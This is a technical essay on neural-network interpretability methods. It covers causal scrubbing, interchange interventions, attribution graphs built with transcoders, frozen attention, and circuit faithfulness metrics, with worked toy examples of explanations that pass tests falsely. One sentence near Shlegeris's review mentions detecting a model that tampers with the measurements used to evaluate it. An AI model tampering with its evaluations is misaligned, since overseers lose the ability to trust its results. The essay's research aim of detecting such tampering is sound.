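Each added claim allows more swaps, so it gives the hypothesis more ways to fail. The full version combines up to 51 different strings in one run. Head 2.1 alone receives 42 of these, one for each position, and the network can answer "unbalanced" if even one position wrongly signals an imbalance. *Causal scrubbing* concludes that the explanation is reasonably accurate but misses some pathways or misidentifies some features.

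These percentages look better than they should because the shuffled loss is so high. About 26% of the strings are balanced. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57, which is 87% on this scale. The full hypothesis does much worse, with a loss of 1.22. Redwood's researchers have replied that the scrubbed network is still very confident, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss, and that recalibrating its probabilities would probably bring the loss well below that of a constant guess. The scrubbed network's accuracy of 82% partly supports them, since always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. According to the appendix, the percentage also shouldn't be read as a fraction of anything, since it can be negative or exceed 100%, and it serves mainly to compare hypotheses.

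Comparing hypotheses was more informative. Claim 1 recovered 93% with the check on the first bracket and 88% without it. This difference supports including the check, but someone who saw only the 88% would have had little reason to suspect that anything was missing. The two versions of the feature agree on most strings, so they allow mostly the same swaps.

A control experiment limits what claim 2 shows about head 0.0. The hypothesis recovered 88% when the head's output came from a suitable string and 84% when it came from a random string, so only 4 of the 88 percentage points depended on the head's information.

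### Induction heads under causal scrubbing

The second test concerned induction heads in a two-layer network. Its previous-token head and induction heads have the same numbers as those in the path patching experiments that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a few months later. The researchers measured the loss only after tokens that induction often helps to continue, whether or not it helped in that text. The loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different, randomly chosen text. Each percentage below is the share of this 0.053 gap that a hypothesis recovered, so the baseline differs from the one for the bracket network.

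The first hypothesis was the simplest account of induction, and it recovered 35%. The researchers then relaxed the hypothesis in several steps:

| Hypothesis | Value | Query | Key | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest account | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads pass on the current and previous tokens | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| Query and key also use a window of three tokens | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
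| Four first-layer heads keep their full input for the query and key | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads pass on only the current token, for the query | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |

The fourth hypothesis scored highest but explained little about what the four heads do. The researchers had noticed that three of them often attend to earlier copies of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, one of these heads attended to every previous "Democratic" in the text. In the first layer, copies of the same token give the head the same information, so the result is much the same as if it had attended only to the current one. The last hypothesis includes this explicitly, which makes it more specific, but it scored lower, at 86%.

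Path patching gave lower scores for similar hypotheses, 28.2% for the simplest account and 55.2% after adding the three-token window. At least two differences between the experiments could explain the gap. The causal scrubbing scores come from tokens where induction is likely to help, while the path patching scores cover all tokens. Causal scrubbing also compares average losses, so improvements on some tokens can offset damage on others, whereas the path patching study averaged the absolute changes.

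This test used only part of the method. The interpretation graph was the model's graph with the unimportant edges removed, and each node stood for everything that passed through it rather than for a particular feature. The experiment therefore swapped inputs only along irrelevant branches, as path patching does. The bracket network better demonstrates swaps between inputs that agree on a feature.

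### Swaps that should change the output

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should not change the behaviour. A hypothesis also predicts how the output will change after other swaps. In the example with three numbers, suppose the input is (5, 1, 7), so A's test succeeds, B's fails and the answer is true. If A instead receives the value it has on (2, 0, 4), both tests fail, and the answer should become false.

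A swap of this kind is an interchange intervention, a concept from the theory of causal abstraction, which describes when a simple causal model accurately summarizes a more detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines it as fixing some of a model's variables to the values they would have on a different input. The researcher makes the same intervention on the network and on the simple model, then compares the results. In an exact abstraction, intervening on the network and translating the result into the simple model's terms gives the same result as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the simple model. Real explanations are approximate, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interventions after which the two outputs match.

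Such swaps can expose errors that causal scrubbing can't detect. Suppose the hypothesis is that A and B each store the complete input, and that D computes the answer from A alone. This is false, since A only tests the first number. But no two different inputs agree on the complete input, so causal scrubbing must give A and B the same input it drew for D. It can still make swaps based on D's feature and at node C, but the hypothesis is correct there, so it scores 100%. An interchange intervention reveals the mistake. If the input is (5, 6, 7) and A's value is taken from (2, 0, 4), the hypothesis predicts false, because 2 and 0 are both below 3. The network outputs true, because B still receives the 6.

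The two methods overlap a great deal. Both replace a value inside the network with its value on another real input, and both allow nested interventions. Geiger and colleagues define recursive interchange interventions, in which the replacement value itself comes from a run with an intervention, and use them to describe path patching. They also express causal scrubbing in the language of causal abstraction.

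Causal scrubbing and the interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues can both handle features that are spread over many neurons. Causal scrubbing does this by rewriting the network's computation, for example by splitting an activation by direction. Distributed interchange interventions convert the activations into new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates and convert back. Distributed alignment search learns these coordinates by adjusting a rotation of the activations until swapping certain rotated coordinates changes the network's output in the way the simple model predicts.

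The main differences lie in which swaps the methods make and in how they judge the result.

| | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | only those that leave every feature consistent with the hypothesis | also those that should change the answer |
| Network's result compared with | its own ordinary performance | the simple model's prediction |
| Comparison | difference between averages | one input at a time, then averaged |
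| Different inputs for two paths through one node | yes | not in the standard form |
| Cost of one run | can grow exponentially | grows in proportion to the graph |

Neither method is stricter in every case. Causal scrubbing uses separate inputs for separate paths, so it can create mixtures that an ordinary interchange intervention can't, which lets it reject hypotheses that interchange interventions accept. Both methods test only the final output, so either can accept an interpretation that includes a part the network doesn't have, as long as that part never affects the answer.

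Swaps that should change the answer can put combinations of values into the network that never occur in the data. The network might then behave strangely even if the explanation is right about normal inputs. Causal scrubbing can also produce unusual combinations, but it keeps the features that reach each node in their normal proportions.

Neither method can detect the effect of a value that is the same on every input, because swapping it changes nothing. Geiger and colleagues contrast this with activation steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen vector to an activation to influence what a model writes. Steering can change such a value, so it can control a network without revealing how the network normally reasons.

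### False explanations that pass

The most serious objections to causal scrubbing concern false hypotheses that score highly. This can happen when errors cancel. Suppose each input consists of three digits followed by either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the sum of all four numbers. A faulty network always answers 2 too high, so its average error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the network ignores the last number.

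Causal scrubbing then takes the last number from a random input. In a quarter of cases, a −1 replaces a 1, which lowers the answer by 2 and happens to correct the network's mistake, so the error is 0. In another quarter, a 1 replaces a −1, and the error becomes 4. In the remaining half, the number doesn't change and the error stays at 2. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

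The average absolute change would reveal the problem, because the error changes by 2 on half of the inputs. Redwood's researchers compared averages instead because part of a network's output may be random noise, and a measure based on individual outputs would require the explanation to account for that noise. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* points out that even a randomly initialised network, which does nothing interesting, would then need a detailed explanation. Changes in error can cancel most when the network makes many mistakes, because only then can a swap improve its answers.

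One reader of the appendix proposed comparing the scrubbed outputs directly with the original ones. His example was a network that computes sin(x) on data where the correct answer is always 0. A scrubbed network that computed cos(x) would have the same average squared error despite being a very different function. The reply was that the researcher can choose a measure that suits the question, and that close outputs don't guarantee a complete explanation either. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), an explanation that mentions a single sin(x) matches its output exactly but misses two of the three components.

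A hypothesis can also use information that the network lacks. The appendix describes a guessing game in which the network has to predict a bit that it can't compute. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. So the network guesses in easy rounds, averaging 0.5 points, and answers "I don't know" in hard rounds, for 0 points. If the two kinds of round are equally common, its overall average is 0.25.

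A false hypothesis could claim that the network gives the correct answer in hard rounds. For each hard round, causal scrubbing draws another round with the same supposed output. Half the time this is another hard round, and the network outputs "I don't know". The other half of the time it is an easy round in which the network's guess happens to match the correct bit for the hard round. The scrubbed network then scores 10 points, so its average in hard rounds rises to 5. In easy rounds its average falls to 0.25, because half of its guesses are replaced by "I don't know". The overall average is about 2.6, ten times the real network's score. A researcher who looks for an exact match would notice this excess, but in a larger hypothesis it could offset a loss elsewhere.

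Ignoring a correlation can also reduce noise. Suppose a network's answer contains the same random error twice, and the error is 1 or −1. The two copies add up to 2 or −2, so the squared error is always 4. If the hypothesis is that the copies are separate, the test draws them from different inputs, so they cancel half the time and the average squared error falls to 2. Something similar happened in one version of the test of head 2.1 in the bracket network. When the researchers took a middle layer's contribution from random strings instead of suitable ones, the loss recovered rose from 77% to 81%. They did not think the more permissive hypothesis deserved the better score.

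Redwood's researchers propose adversarial validation as a remedy, in which an opponent may add details to a hypothesis. A swap is then allowed only if it fits both the original hypothesis and the addition. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original left out something important. In the guessing game, the opponent could add that the kind of round matters. Hard rounds would then receive inputs only from hard rounds, and the extra points would disappear.

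This doesn't help in the example with the four numbers, because adding to the hypothesis that the last number matters restores the original network, whose average error is also 2. An opponent who picks the worst swaps the hypothesis allows would do better. Always supplying a 1 raises the average error to 3, because the answer is 2 too high when the last number is really 1 and 4 too high when it is −1.

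The proposal also doesn't settle what to do if the opponent wants to rewrite the model's graph in a form that doesn't fit the original hypothesis. Nobody involved knew how to combine the two. The appendix suggests that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation, and compares interpretability to ordinary argument, where a later consideration can overturn a conclusion that seemed well supported.

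### Claims that the swaps cannot separate

Causal scrubbing must give two hypotheses the same score if they allow the same swaps, which happens when two features always occur together in the dataset. If the texts always mention Paris and France together, a node that detects one will pass as a detector of the other. Features that tend to occur together cause a milder form of the problem, as with the two versions of the count test.

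A hypothesis can also describe several operations as one node. Suppose part of a network takes two positive numbers, x and y, calculates 1/x and 1/y, and tests whether 1/x is smaller. This gives the same answer as testing whether x is greater than y, so a hypothesis with a single node for "x is greater than y" will score perfectly even though the network never compares x and y directly.

The usual reply is that such an interpretation isn't false. A node of the interpretation graph describes what part of the network computes, not how. To make a claim about the method, the researcher has to give the intermediate steps their own nodes. If a network adds four digits in order, the researcher can claim that a particular node holds the sum of the first two. A rival claim that it holds the sum of the last two would allow swaps that change the first two, and those swaps would make the network's answers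 wrong.

Detailed features are also a problem because the dataset may contain too few inputs that share them. *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a text with a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317, and a certain surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. Probably only one text in a large collection fits this description, so the program can only replace that text with itself, and the hypothesis passes without being tested. Researchers can avoid this by writing new texts with the same names in the same places, but for many features nobody has a way to produce matching inputs.

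The same problem is more common with continuous features. If a node represents a temperature, inputs with 20.31 and 20.32 degrees should be nearly interchangeable, but the algorithm only allows swaps between exactly equal values. Redwood's researchers call this inconsistent, since they accept imperfect scores but require perfect agreement for swaps. They experimented with a more general version in which a hypothesis assigns different probabilities to different swaps. This would allow approximate matches, but it raises questions they had not settled, such as how to combine two hypotheses.

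A score is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many swaps the hypothesis allowed. For example, the hypothesis that everything matters allows no swaps, so it always scores 100%. The appendix mentions one possible correction, a limit on how far a hypothesis may reduce the entropy of the swaps, but leaves open how to reward specific explanations.

### How researchers have used the method

Redwood's researchers expected causal scrubbing to become a large part of their work. One of them, Buck Shlegeris, later wrote in a review on the page of *Causal scrubbing* that there had been little follow-up. He suspected that people avoided the method because it is hard to implement and makes their explanations look bad. He thinks the explanations really are poor, and doubts that anyone has produced a highly faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy. The team abandoned interpretability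 research because of the results a few months after publication, and he was glad it did. He now recommends judging work on a model's internals by whether it helps with practical tasks, such as detecting when a model tampers with the measurements used to evaluate it.

He still considered the measure the most reasonable one available, and didn't think a simpler algorithm would have worked. He argued that a researcher has to apply all of an explanation's swaps at once to get a single number for the whole explanation. The induction results support this, since the three claims did far better when tested separately than together.

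Another researcher replied that people had used the method more than Shlegeris suggested, mostly on very small networks. He had written his own version to check a published explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic, the kind used for hours on a clock, and found that the explanation held up well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. These successes also fit Shlegeris's account, because the networks had a simple algorithm to find.

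## Circuits that hold only for the input they were built on

A complete expression circuit gives the network's true output on any input that fits it, because there is a path from the input node to every value that depends on the input. Many of the graphs that researchers study lack some of these paths. To make a graph easier to read, researchers store some intermediate values as constants, or keep a few components and replace the rest with fixed values. Such a graph can match the network exactly on one input but give the wrong output on another.

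### One factor frozen at 3

In the small network, f1 squares the value at A, so a researcher can write f1(a) as a · a without changing any output. Suppose the researcher then freezes one factor at 3, its value on the input 1. The graph now computes 3 · A + A. Since A is 3x, this equals 12x, while the network computes 9x² + 3x.

| Stored input | A | Frozen f1 (3 · A) | Output of the frozen graph | Output of the network |
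|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 36 | 90 |

At x = 2 the live factor rises to 6 but the frozen one stays at 3, so the graph gives 24 instead of 42. The agreement at 0 is a coincidence, so checking the graph on that input would be misleading. Swapping the input leaves the frozen 3 unchanged, like any other leftover constant. Getting 42 requires running the network on 2 as far as A, then replacing the stored 3 with 6.

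Researchers freeze values so that the contributions of different paths add up. The next table repeats the earlier path swaps, in which each copy of the input changes from 1 to 2.

| Copy that changes | Effect in the network | Effect in the frozen graph |
|---|---|---|
| x1 (through f0 and f1) | 16 | 6 |
| x2 (through f1 only) | 7 | 3 |
| x3 (through f0 only) | 2 | 2 |
| x4 (through neither) | 1 | 1 |
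| all four | 30 | 12 |

In the frozen graph, the four separate effects add up to exactly 12, with no interaction left over. But the effects of the two paths through f1 are less than half their true size.

### Replacing the MLP layers

*Circuit Tracing* makes the same trade-off to explain language models. Its attribution graphs show how the features active on one prompt lead to a particular next token. It freezes enough of the model to make the direct effect of one feature on another linear.

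The features come from transcoders. A neuron in an MLP layer often responds to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates the layer using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

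a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,k→ℓ · a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the feature activations, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a threshold. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual outputs, plus a penalty on feature activity.

Replacing the real MLP outputs with the predictions produces a replacement model. It freezes nothing, so it can run on any prompt, but it only approximates the original model. Anthropic's largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and the resulting replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs in an image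 generator, FLUX.1[schnell]. The new images kept the composition and the placement of objects but differed from the originals in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

To remove these errors on one prompt, the researcher builds a local replacement model. They run the original model on that prompt, subtract each predicted MLP output from the actual one, and add the difference back in as an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns and the layer normalisation denominators. The local replacement model then behaves identically to the original on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

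Suppose a transcoder approximates f1 with a single feature, max(0, 5a − 7). On the input 1, A is 3 and the feature gives 8 instead of 9, so the researcher stores an error of 1 and the output is 8 + 1 + 3 = 12. On the input 2, A is 6 and the feature gives 23. The correct error is now 13, which would make the output 23 + 13 + 6 = 42. With the stored error of 1, the output is 23 + 1 + 6 = 30, hardly better than the 29 it would be with no correction.

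### What a new prompt changes

Most of the numbers in a local replacement model are weights, which stay the same for every prompt. The rest come from running the model on one particular prompt.

| Part of the graph | Same for a new prompt? |
|---|---|
| Weights of the model and the transcoder | yes |
| Token embeddings at the input nodes | no, look up the new tokens |
| Attention patterns | no, recompute |
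| Normalisation denominators | no, recompute |
| Error terms | no, recompute |
| Active features and the edges between them | no, recompute |

An attention head multiplies how much it attends to each position by the information at that position, and both depend on the prompt. If a researcher freezes the attention pattern, only the information can change when the prompt does. For example, suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob and ends with "Aunt". An induction head attends to "Sally". If the researcher changes the last word to "Uncle" but keeps the old attention pattern, the graph still copies from "Sally", while the real head would attend to "Bob".

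Reusing the normalisation denominator from the original input can make the output for a new input the wrong size. A simplified form of normalisation divides a vector by its length, so (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the vector to (6, 8) should give the same result, but dividing by the frozen 5 gives (1.2, 1.6).

A new prompt can also turn features on or off. *Circuit Tracing* still applies each feature's activation threshold, but its graphs normally show only the features active on the original prompt, so features that only the new prompt activates have no node. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also freezes the thresholds, which makes the model fully linear around the original prompt. These limits matter when a prediction depends on a feature being inactive. In one of Anthropic's case studies, "can't answer" features were inactive because the model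 recognised the name in the question. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

*Circuit Tracing* likens the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. The frozen version of the small network is a weaker approximation. It matches the network's value at x = 1, but its slope there is 12 instead of 21, so it is inaccurate even for very small changes in x.

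### Swapping, rebuilding and intervening

A researcher who wants to know what an attribution graph implies about another prompt can do three different things. In the small network, each gives a different number:

- Swap the input in the frozen graph. This gives 24, the output of the graph, which need not be the output of the network.
- Rebuild the graph from a new run. With the frozen factor updated to 6, the output is 42, as it should be.
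- Keep the original input and change an intermediate value in the network itself. If f0 gives 4 instead of 2, the network outputs 30. The frozen graph predicts only 20.

Rebuilding always reproduces the original model's output, so a match is no evidence that the explanation is good. If a useless transcoder predicted zero for every MLP, its error terms would equal the entire MLP outputs, and its local replacement model would still match perfectly. Researchers therefore measure how much of a graph's influence comes from errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of influence from the token embeddings to the predicted token that travels only through non-error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient, with partial credit when features supply some of an important node's input. For one prompt in *Circuit Tracing*, the replacement scores were 0.61 for a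 cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for separate transcoders for each layer, but the completeness scores were 0.80 and 0.78.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows how error terms can hide a mismatch between a transcoder and the model. It changed the model instead of the prompt, editing one fact in the weights and reusing the old transcoder. Over 20 trials, on prompts meant to elicit the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3. Completeness fell by only about 0.06, because the error terms absorbed what the transcoder could no longer model. Neither score changed appreciably on prompts about related facts.

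Rebuilding the graph is also slow. Each new graph needs a forward pass, then attribution over every active feature at every token position. *Cross-Layer TopK* describes an evaluation on even 100 prompts as substantial.

### Testing graphs in the underlying model

Only the third approach tests whether the original model uses the mechanism in the graph. *Circuit Tracing* ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the activations of later features changed. It compared these changes with the influence between each pair of features in the graphs. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly.

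A stricter test compared, layer by layer, the effects of making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer after the change, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies then grew considerably with each layer. The effects differed more in size than in direction, and Anthropic's researchers suspect this is because of the missing normalisation denominators.

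These tests are easier to pass than they may appear, because the researchers also froze the attention patterns in the original model. In the small network, this would be like holding one factor at 3 while changing f0. The experiment would then give 20, as the graph predicts, although the intact network gives 30. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that frozen attention nearly guarantees the direct effect of one feature on another. The informative part of the test is whether a change in one feature carries through a second to a third.

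Hanna and colleagues used separate graphs for two prompts to plan an intervention in the language model Gemma-2 2B. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its graph included features for Texas. The other named Oakland, and its graph included features for California. The researchers then ran the model on the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features by −4, and set the California features to ten times their value on the Oakland prompt. Before this, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 0.441. Afterwards, it gave "Sacramento" the highest probability, 0.303, and "Austin" 0.087.

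Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt should also produce "Sacramento", but wouldn't show that the model first identifies the state. The intervention on the features is evidence that it does, but weaker evidence about how much these features normally contribute, since nothing suggests that an ordinary prompt would activate them at ten times their usual strength.

Interventions on features also don't always correspond to a change of prompt. For the sum 36 + 59, Anthropic's researchers reversed the sign of features for the final 6, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98, as if the sum were 39 + 59. When they reversed the features for the final 9 instead, it answered 91. If the model were repeating the remaining digit, it would have answered 92, the sum of 36 and 56.

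### A graph for the year 1711

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a replication by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows what happens to features from a single graph when the input changes. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small. About 79 features were active per token, and the replacement model had a token accuracy of 59%. The researchers studied the task of completing a year with a larger one, for which earlier work had found a circuit.

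The researchers built a single graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and used it to choose the most influential features. They then ran the local replacement model on about 100 versions of the sentence, one for each starting year, and recorded how strongly each feature promoted each possible answer.

Some features were very narrow. One contributed only when the starting year was between 06 and 14, and another only when it was 11. A third promoted years above about 60 whatever the starting year, so it favoured 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another worked only for starting years below 27 and promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. The neurons in the earlier circuit followed the starting year more consistently, but that study had chosen them using many prompts. Goodfire suggests combining scores from several prompts might remove some of the distracting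 features.

A graph built for the year 1711 would therefore miss features that matter for 1745 and include some that have no effect there. The researchers suspect that many similar features exist for other narrow ranges of years, but they didn't build graphs for other years to check. It also isn't entirely clear how narrow the features are, because the one that contributed only for the year 11 also responded before many other small numbers in ordinary text.

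### Bringing attention back into the graph

Frozen attention leaves out the most important step in some computations. When Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it predicts "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this information. Before the step that turns scores into proportions, an attention score is a product of the streams at two positions. If the stream at one position is the sum of features q1 and q2, and the stream at the other is the sum of k1 and k2, the score splits into four terms:

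q1·k1 + q1·k2 + q2·k1 + q2·k2

(Each product also includes the head's weights, and a real score also has terms for biases and errors.) The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend to that position. The researchers also calculated how much of each edge in the graph passes through each head.

For "Aunt Sally", important heads responded to features for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed these features at "Sally", but only in the heads' attention computation, the model began to predict generic names for an aunt. They had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, but in fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention. The researchers suspect that later heads normally compensate when an earlier one stops attending, which freezing their attention prevents. Experiments with frozen attention can therefore exaggerate how much a few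 heads matter.

Swapping one word can also change which attention heads carry the information. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". In both prompts, generic noun features at "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, but through different heads. One set attends when the colour matches the fruit, and the other when it doesn't. The frozen attention pattern from the "yellow" prompt therefore already contains the result of the comparison. When the researchers let attention be recomputed, strengthening a feature for red and weakening one for yellow in the inputs to these heads changed the answer to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, so some components do keep their role across quite different prompts.

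The extended graphs are still specific to one prompt. To keep the number of attention paths manageable, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with features of the residual stream at every layer. This makes the effects through MLP layers nonlinear again, and they warn that the attributions may be highly local to the prompt. Their method also explains each position's attention score separately, but a head's final attention to a position depends on how its score compares with the others.

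Further training can make a model's attention easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares ordinary GPT-2 with a version trained further to use sparse attention. On ten attribution graphs, the sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. But the simpler graphs describe the further-trained model, and the original may work differently.

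### Fixed values outside a circuit

Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers have no transcoder errors, but testing them also involves constants, because the researcher sets everything outside the circuit to a baseline value, such as zero, a mean or a value from another input. For example, if a circuit of the small network leaves out f0, the researcher sets f0 to one of these values.

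| Value in place of f0 | Output at x = 1 (network: 12) | Output at x = 2 (network: 42) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 4, its mean over the inputs 1 and 3 | 30 | 42 |
| 6, its value on the input 3 | 56 | 72 |

With the mean, the circuit gives the correct output at x = 2, because the mean, 4, happens to be the value of f0 there. At x = 1, the same circuit gives 30 instead of 12.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* measured this effect in 2024 on the circuit for the names task in GPT-2 Small. It scored the circuit by its logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. The original study had reported 87%, replacing whole components with mean values and keeping the circuit's components active only at specified token positions. Replacing edges instead of components raised the scores substantially, with a median well above 100%, even though this test best matched the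 original description of the circuit. Taking replacement values from individual prompts generally lowered the scores, as did ignoring token positions.

A circuit's score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original study divided averages, and its circuit scored considerably higher when the percentages were calculated first.

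The average score can also be near 100% even when the circuit is far off on individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get this high when the full model gives the two names almost equal logits. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%.

The choice of baseline can even determine which circuit counts as correct. The same paper examined a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a program instead of training it, so they knew its algorithm. At every position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions. Replacing that edge's value with its value on another text of the same length changes nothing, so under this baseline the circuit doesn't need the edge. If the value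 is set to zero instead, the position information is lost and the edge must be included.

Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods that replaced values in the network with values from other inputs, or approximated doing so. They judged the methods against the circuit that is correct when values are replaced with zeros, and all three appeared to make mistakes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared them with the circuit that is correct for replacements from other inputs, and adapted two of them to work on edges. All three then found the circuit perfectly. *CircuitKIT* responds to this problem by reporting results for several kinds of baseline separately.

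### Circuits that depend on token positions

A circuit that specifies token positions applies only to texts where those positions have the same roles. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the second "John" is the tenth token, counting the comma. If "store" becomes "shopping centre", a circuit that reads the tenth token will read the comma instead.

Ignoring positions avoids this mismatch but makes the circuit less precise. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that a circuit without positions has to include an edge at every position or at none. If a text has 15 tokens and an edge matters at only one of them, the circuit includes 14 copies it doesn't need. A search that adds up effects over positions can also miss an edge whose effects cancel, such as +3 at one position and −3 at another.

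The paper's solution is to label spans of text by their role. In the names task, a researcher could label the first name, the second name and the repeated name, then define edges between those spans instead of between numbered positions. The paper calls a set of these labels a schema, and uses language models to write and apply schemas. The resulting circuits balanced size and faithfulness better than circuits without positions.

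A schema that labels spans of text lets a circuit apply to texts of different lengths. The circuit still can't apply to a text that lacks one of the labelled spans, and the model may treat a span differently when the wording changes, even if the label stays the same.

### From one prompt to a whole task

To find out whether a circuit works on other inputs, researchers have to test the same circuit on them without searching for a new one. *CircuitKIT* includes a transfer score that compares a circuit's faithfulness on its original task with its faithfulness on a related one. A low score could mean that the model uses a different mechanism for the related task, but it could also come from random variation in the test prompts.

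Rai and colleagues allowed for this variation when they tested circuits across versions of a task. For each version, they estimated how much two measurements of the same circuit's faithfulness could differ when only the 200 test prompts changed. They used the larger of the two versions' estimates as a margin, and counted a transfer as a failure only if the transferred circuit's faithfulness fell below that of the target version's own circuit by more than this margin. Suppose the target's own circuit has a faithfulness of 90%, the transferred circuit has 84%, and the estimates for the two versions are 4 and 7 percentage points. The transfer wouldn't count as a failure, because the shortfall of 6 points is smaller than the 7-point margin.

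Chance in the choice of test prompts is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures they counted. But the criterion compares the transferred circuit with another circuit, so a transfer can count as a success even when both circuits describe the model poorly.

The features in a feature circuit may also not recur on other inputs. Anthropic's researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that each relevant feature was active on only some of them. Features tended to be more specific in larger transcoders. Two graphs for the same prediction could therefore have no features in common even if the model's computation were much the same. Researchers usually group related features by hand, which makes graphs easier to compare but depends on their judgement.

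When one feature affects another directly through the residual stream, the weight between them is the same for every prompt, and only the first feature's activation varies. *Circuit Tracing* used these weights to study addition across all 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. Among features active on at least ten of the problems, most connections made sense. For example, a feature for adding 6 and 9 promotes sums ending in 5.

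Outside such a narrow task, many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together, so these weights have no effect on real text. The weights also omit effects that pass through attention, which depend on the prompt. *Circuit Tracing* calls its attribution graphs only "locally valid", and Hanna and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to combine circuits from individual inputs into one mechanism for a task.

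## What input swaps cannot establish

When researchers swap the input along one path, they usually infer that the network uses the path if the output changes and ignores it if the output stays the same. Either inference can be wrong, even when the graph contains no frozen values and the program calculates everything correctly.

### Rewriting the graph changes the paths

The small network computes 9x² + 3x. This formula has its own graph, with only two copies of the input, one in the squared term and one in the tripled term. Changing the first copy from 1 to 2 raises the output by 27, and changing the second raises it by 3. Together, the two changes account for the whole effect of 30.

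In the original graph, the two paths through f1 had separate effects of 16 and 7, with an interaction of 4. The new graph has no f0 and no A, so it has no counterpart to this split. Multiplying out the square gives a third graph, since (2x + x)² = 4x² + 4x² + x².

| Graph | Effects of separate swaps | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, treeified | 16, 7, 2, 1 | 4 | 30 |
| 9x² + 3x | 27, 3 | 0 | 30 |
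| 4x² + 4x² + x² + 3x | 12, 12, 3, 3 | 0 | 30 |

The three graphs give the same output for every input, but one path accounts for 90% of the effect in the second graph and no path accounts for more than 40% in the third. A claim about how much a path matters therefore has to specify the graph.

Rewriting the formula can even create paths. Adding 100x and then subtracting it leaves the output the same on every input. But each new term has its own copy of the input, and changing only one of these copies from 1 to 2 changes the output by 100. The trained network contains neither term, so these large effects are not evidence about how it works.

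Researchers could avoid invented paths by accepting only the operations that the program runs. But this would also exclude treeified graphs and direct edges between distant parts of a transformer, because the program keeps only a running total of the parts' outputs. It would also exclude some reasonable hypotheses that researchers can state only after rewriting the graph. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a single neuron that stores two independent variables. No node in the original graph holds either variable alone, so the appendix expands the neuron's formula into one term for each variable and an interference term. It then takes the interference term from a random other input. This changes which examples have errors, but the average loss stays about the same if the rest of the network doesn't compensate for the interference.

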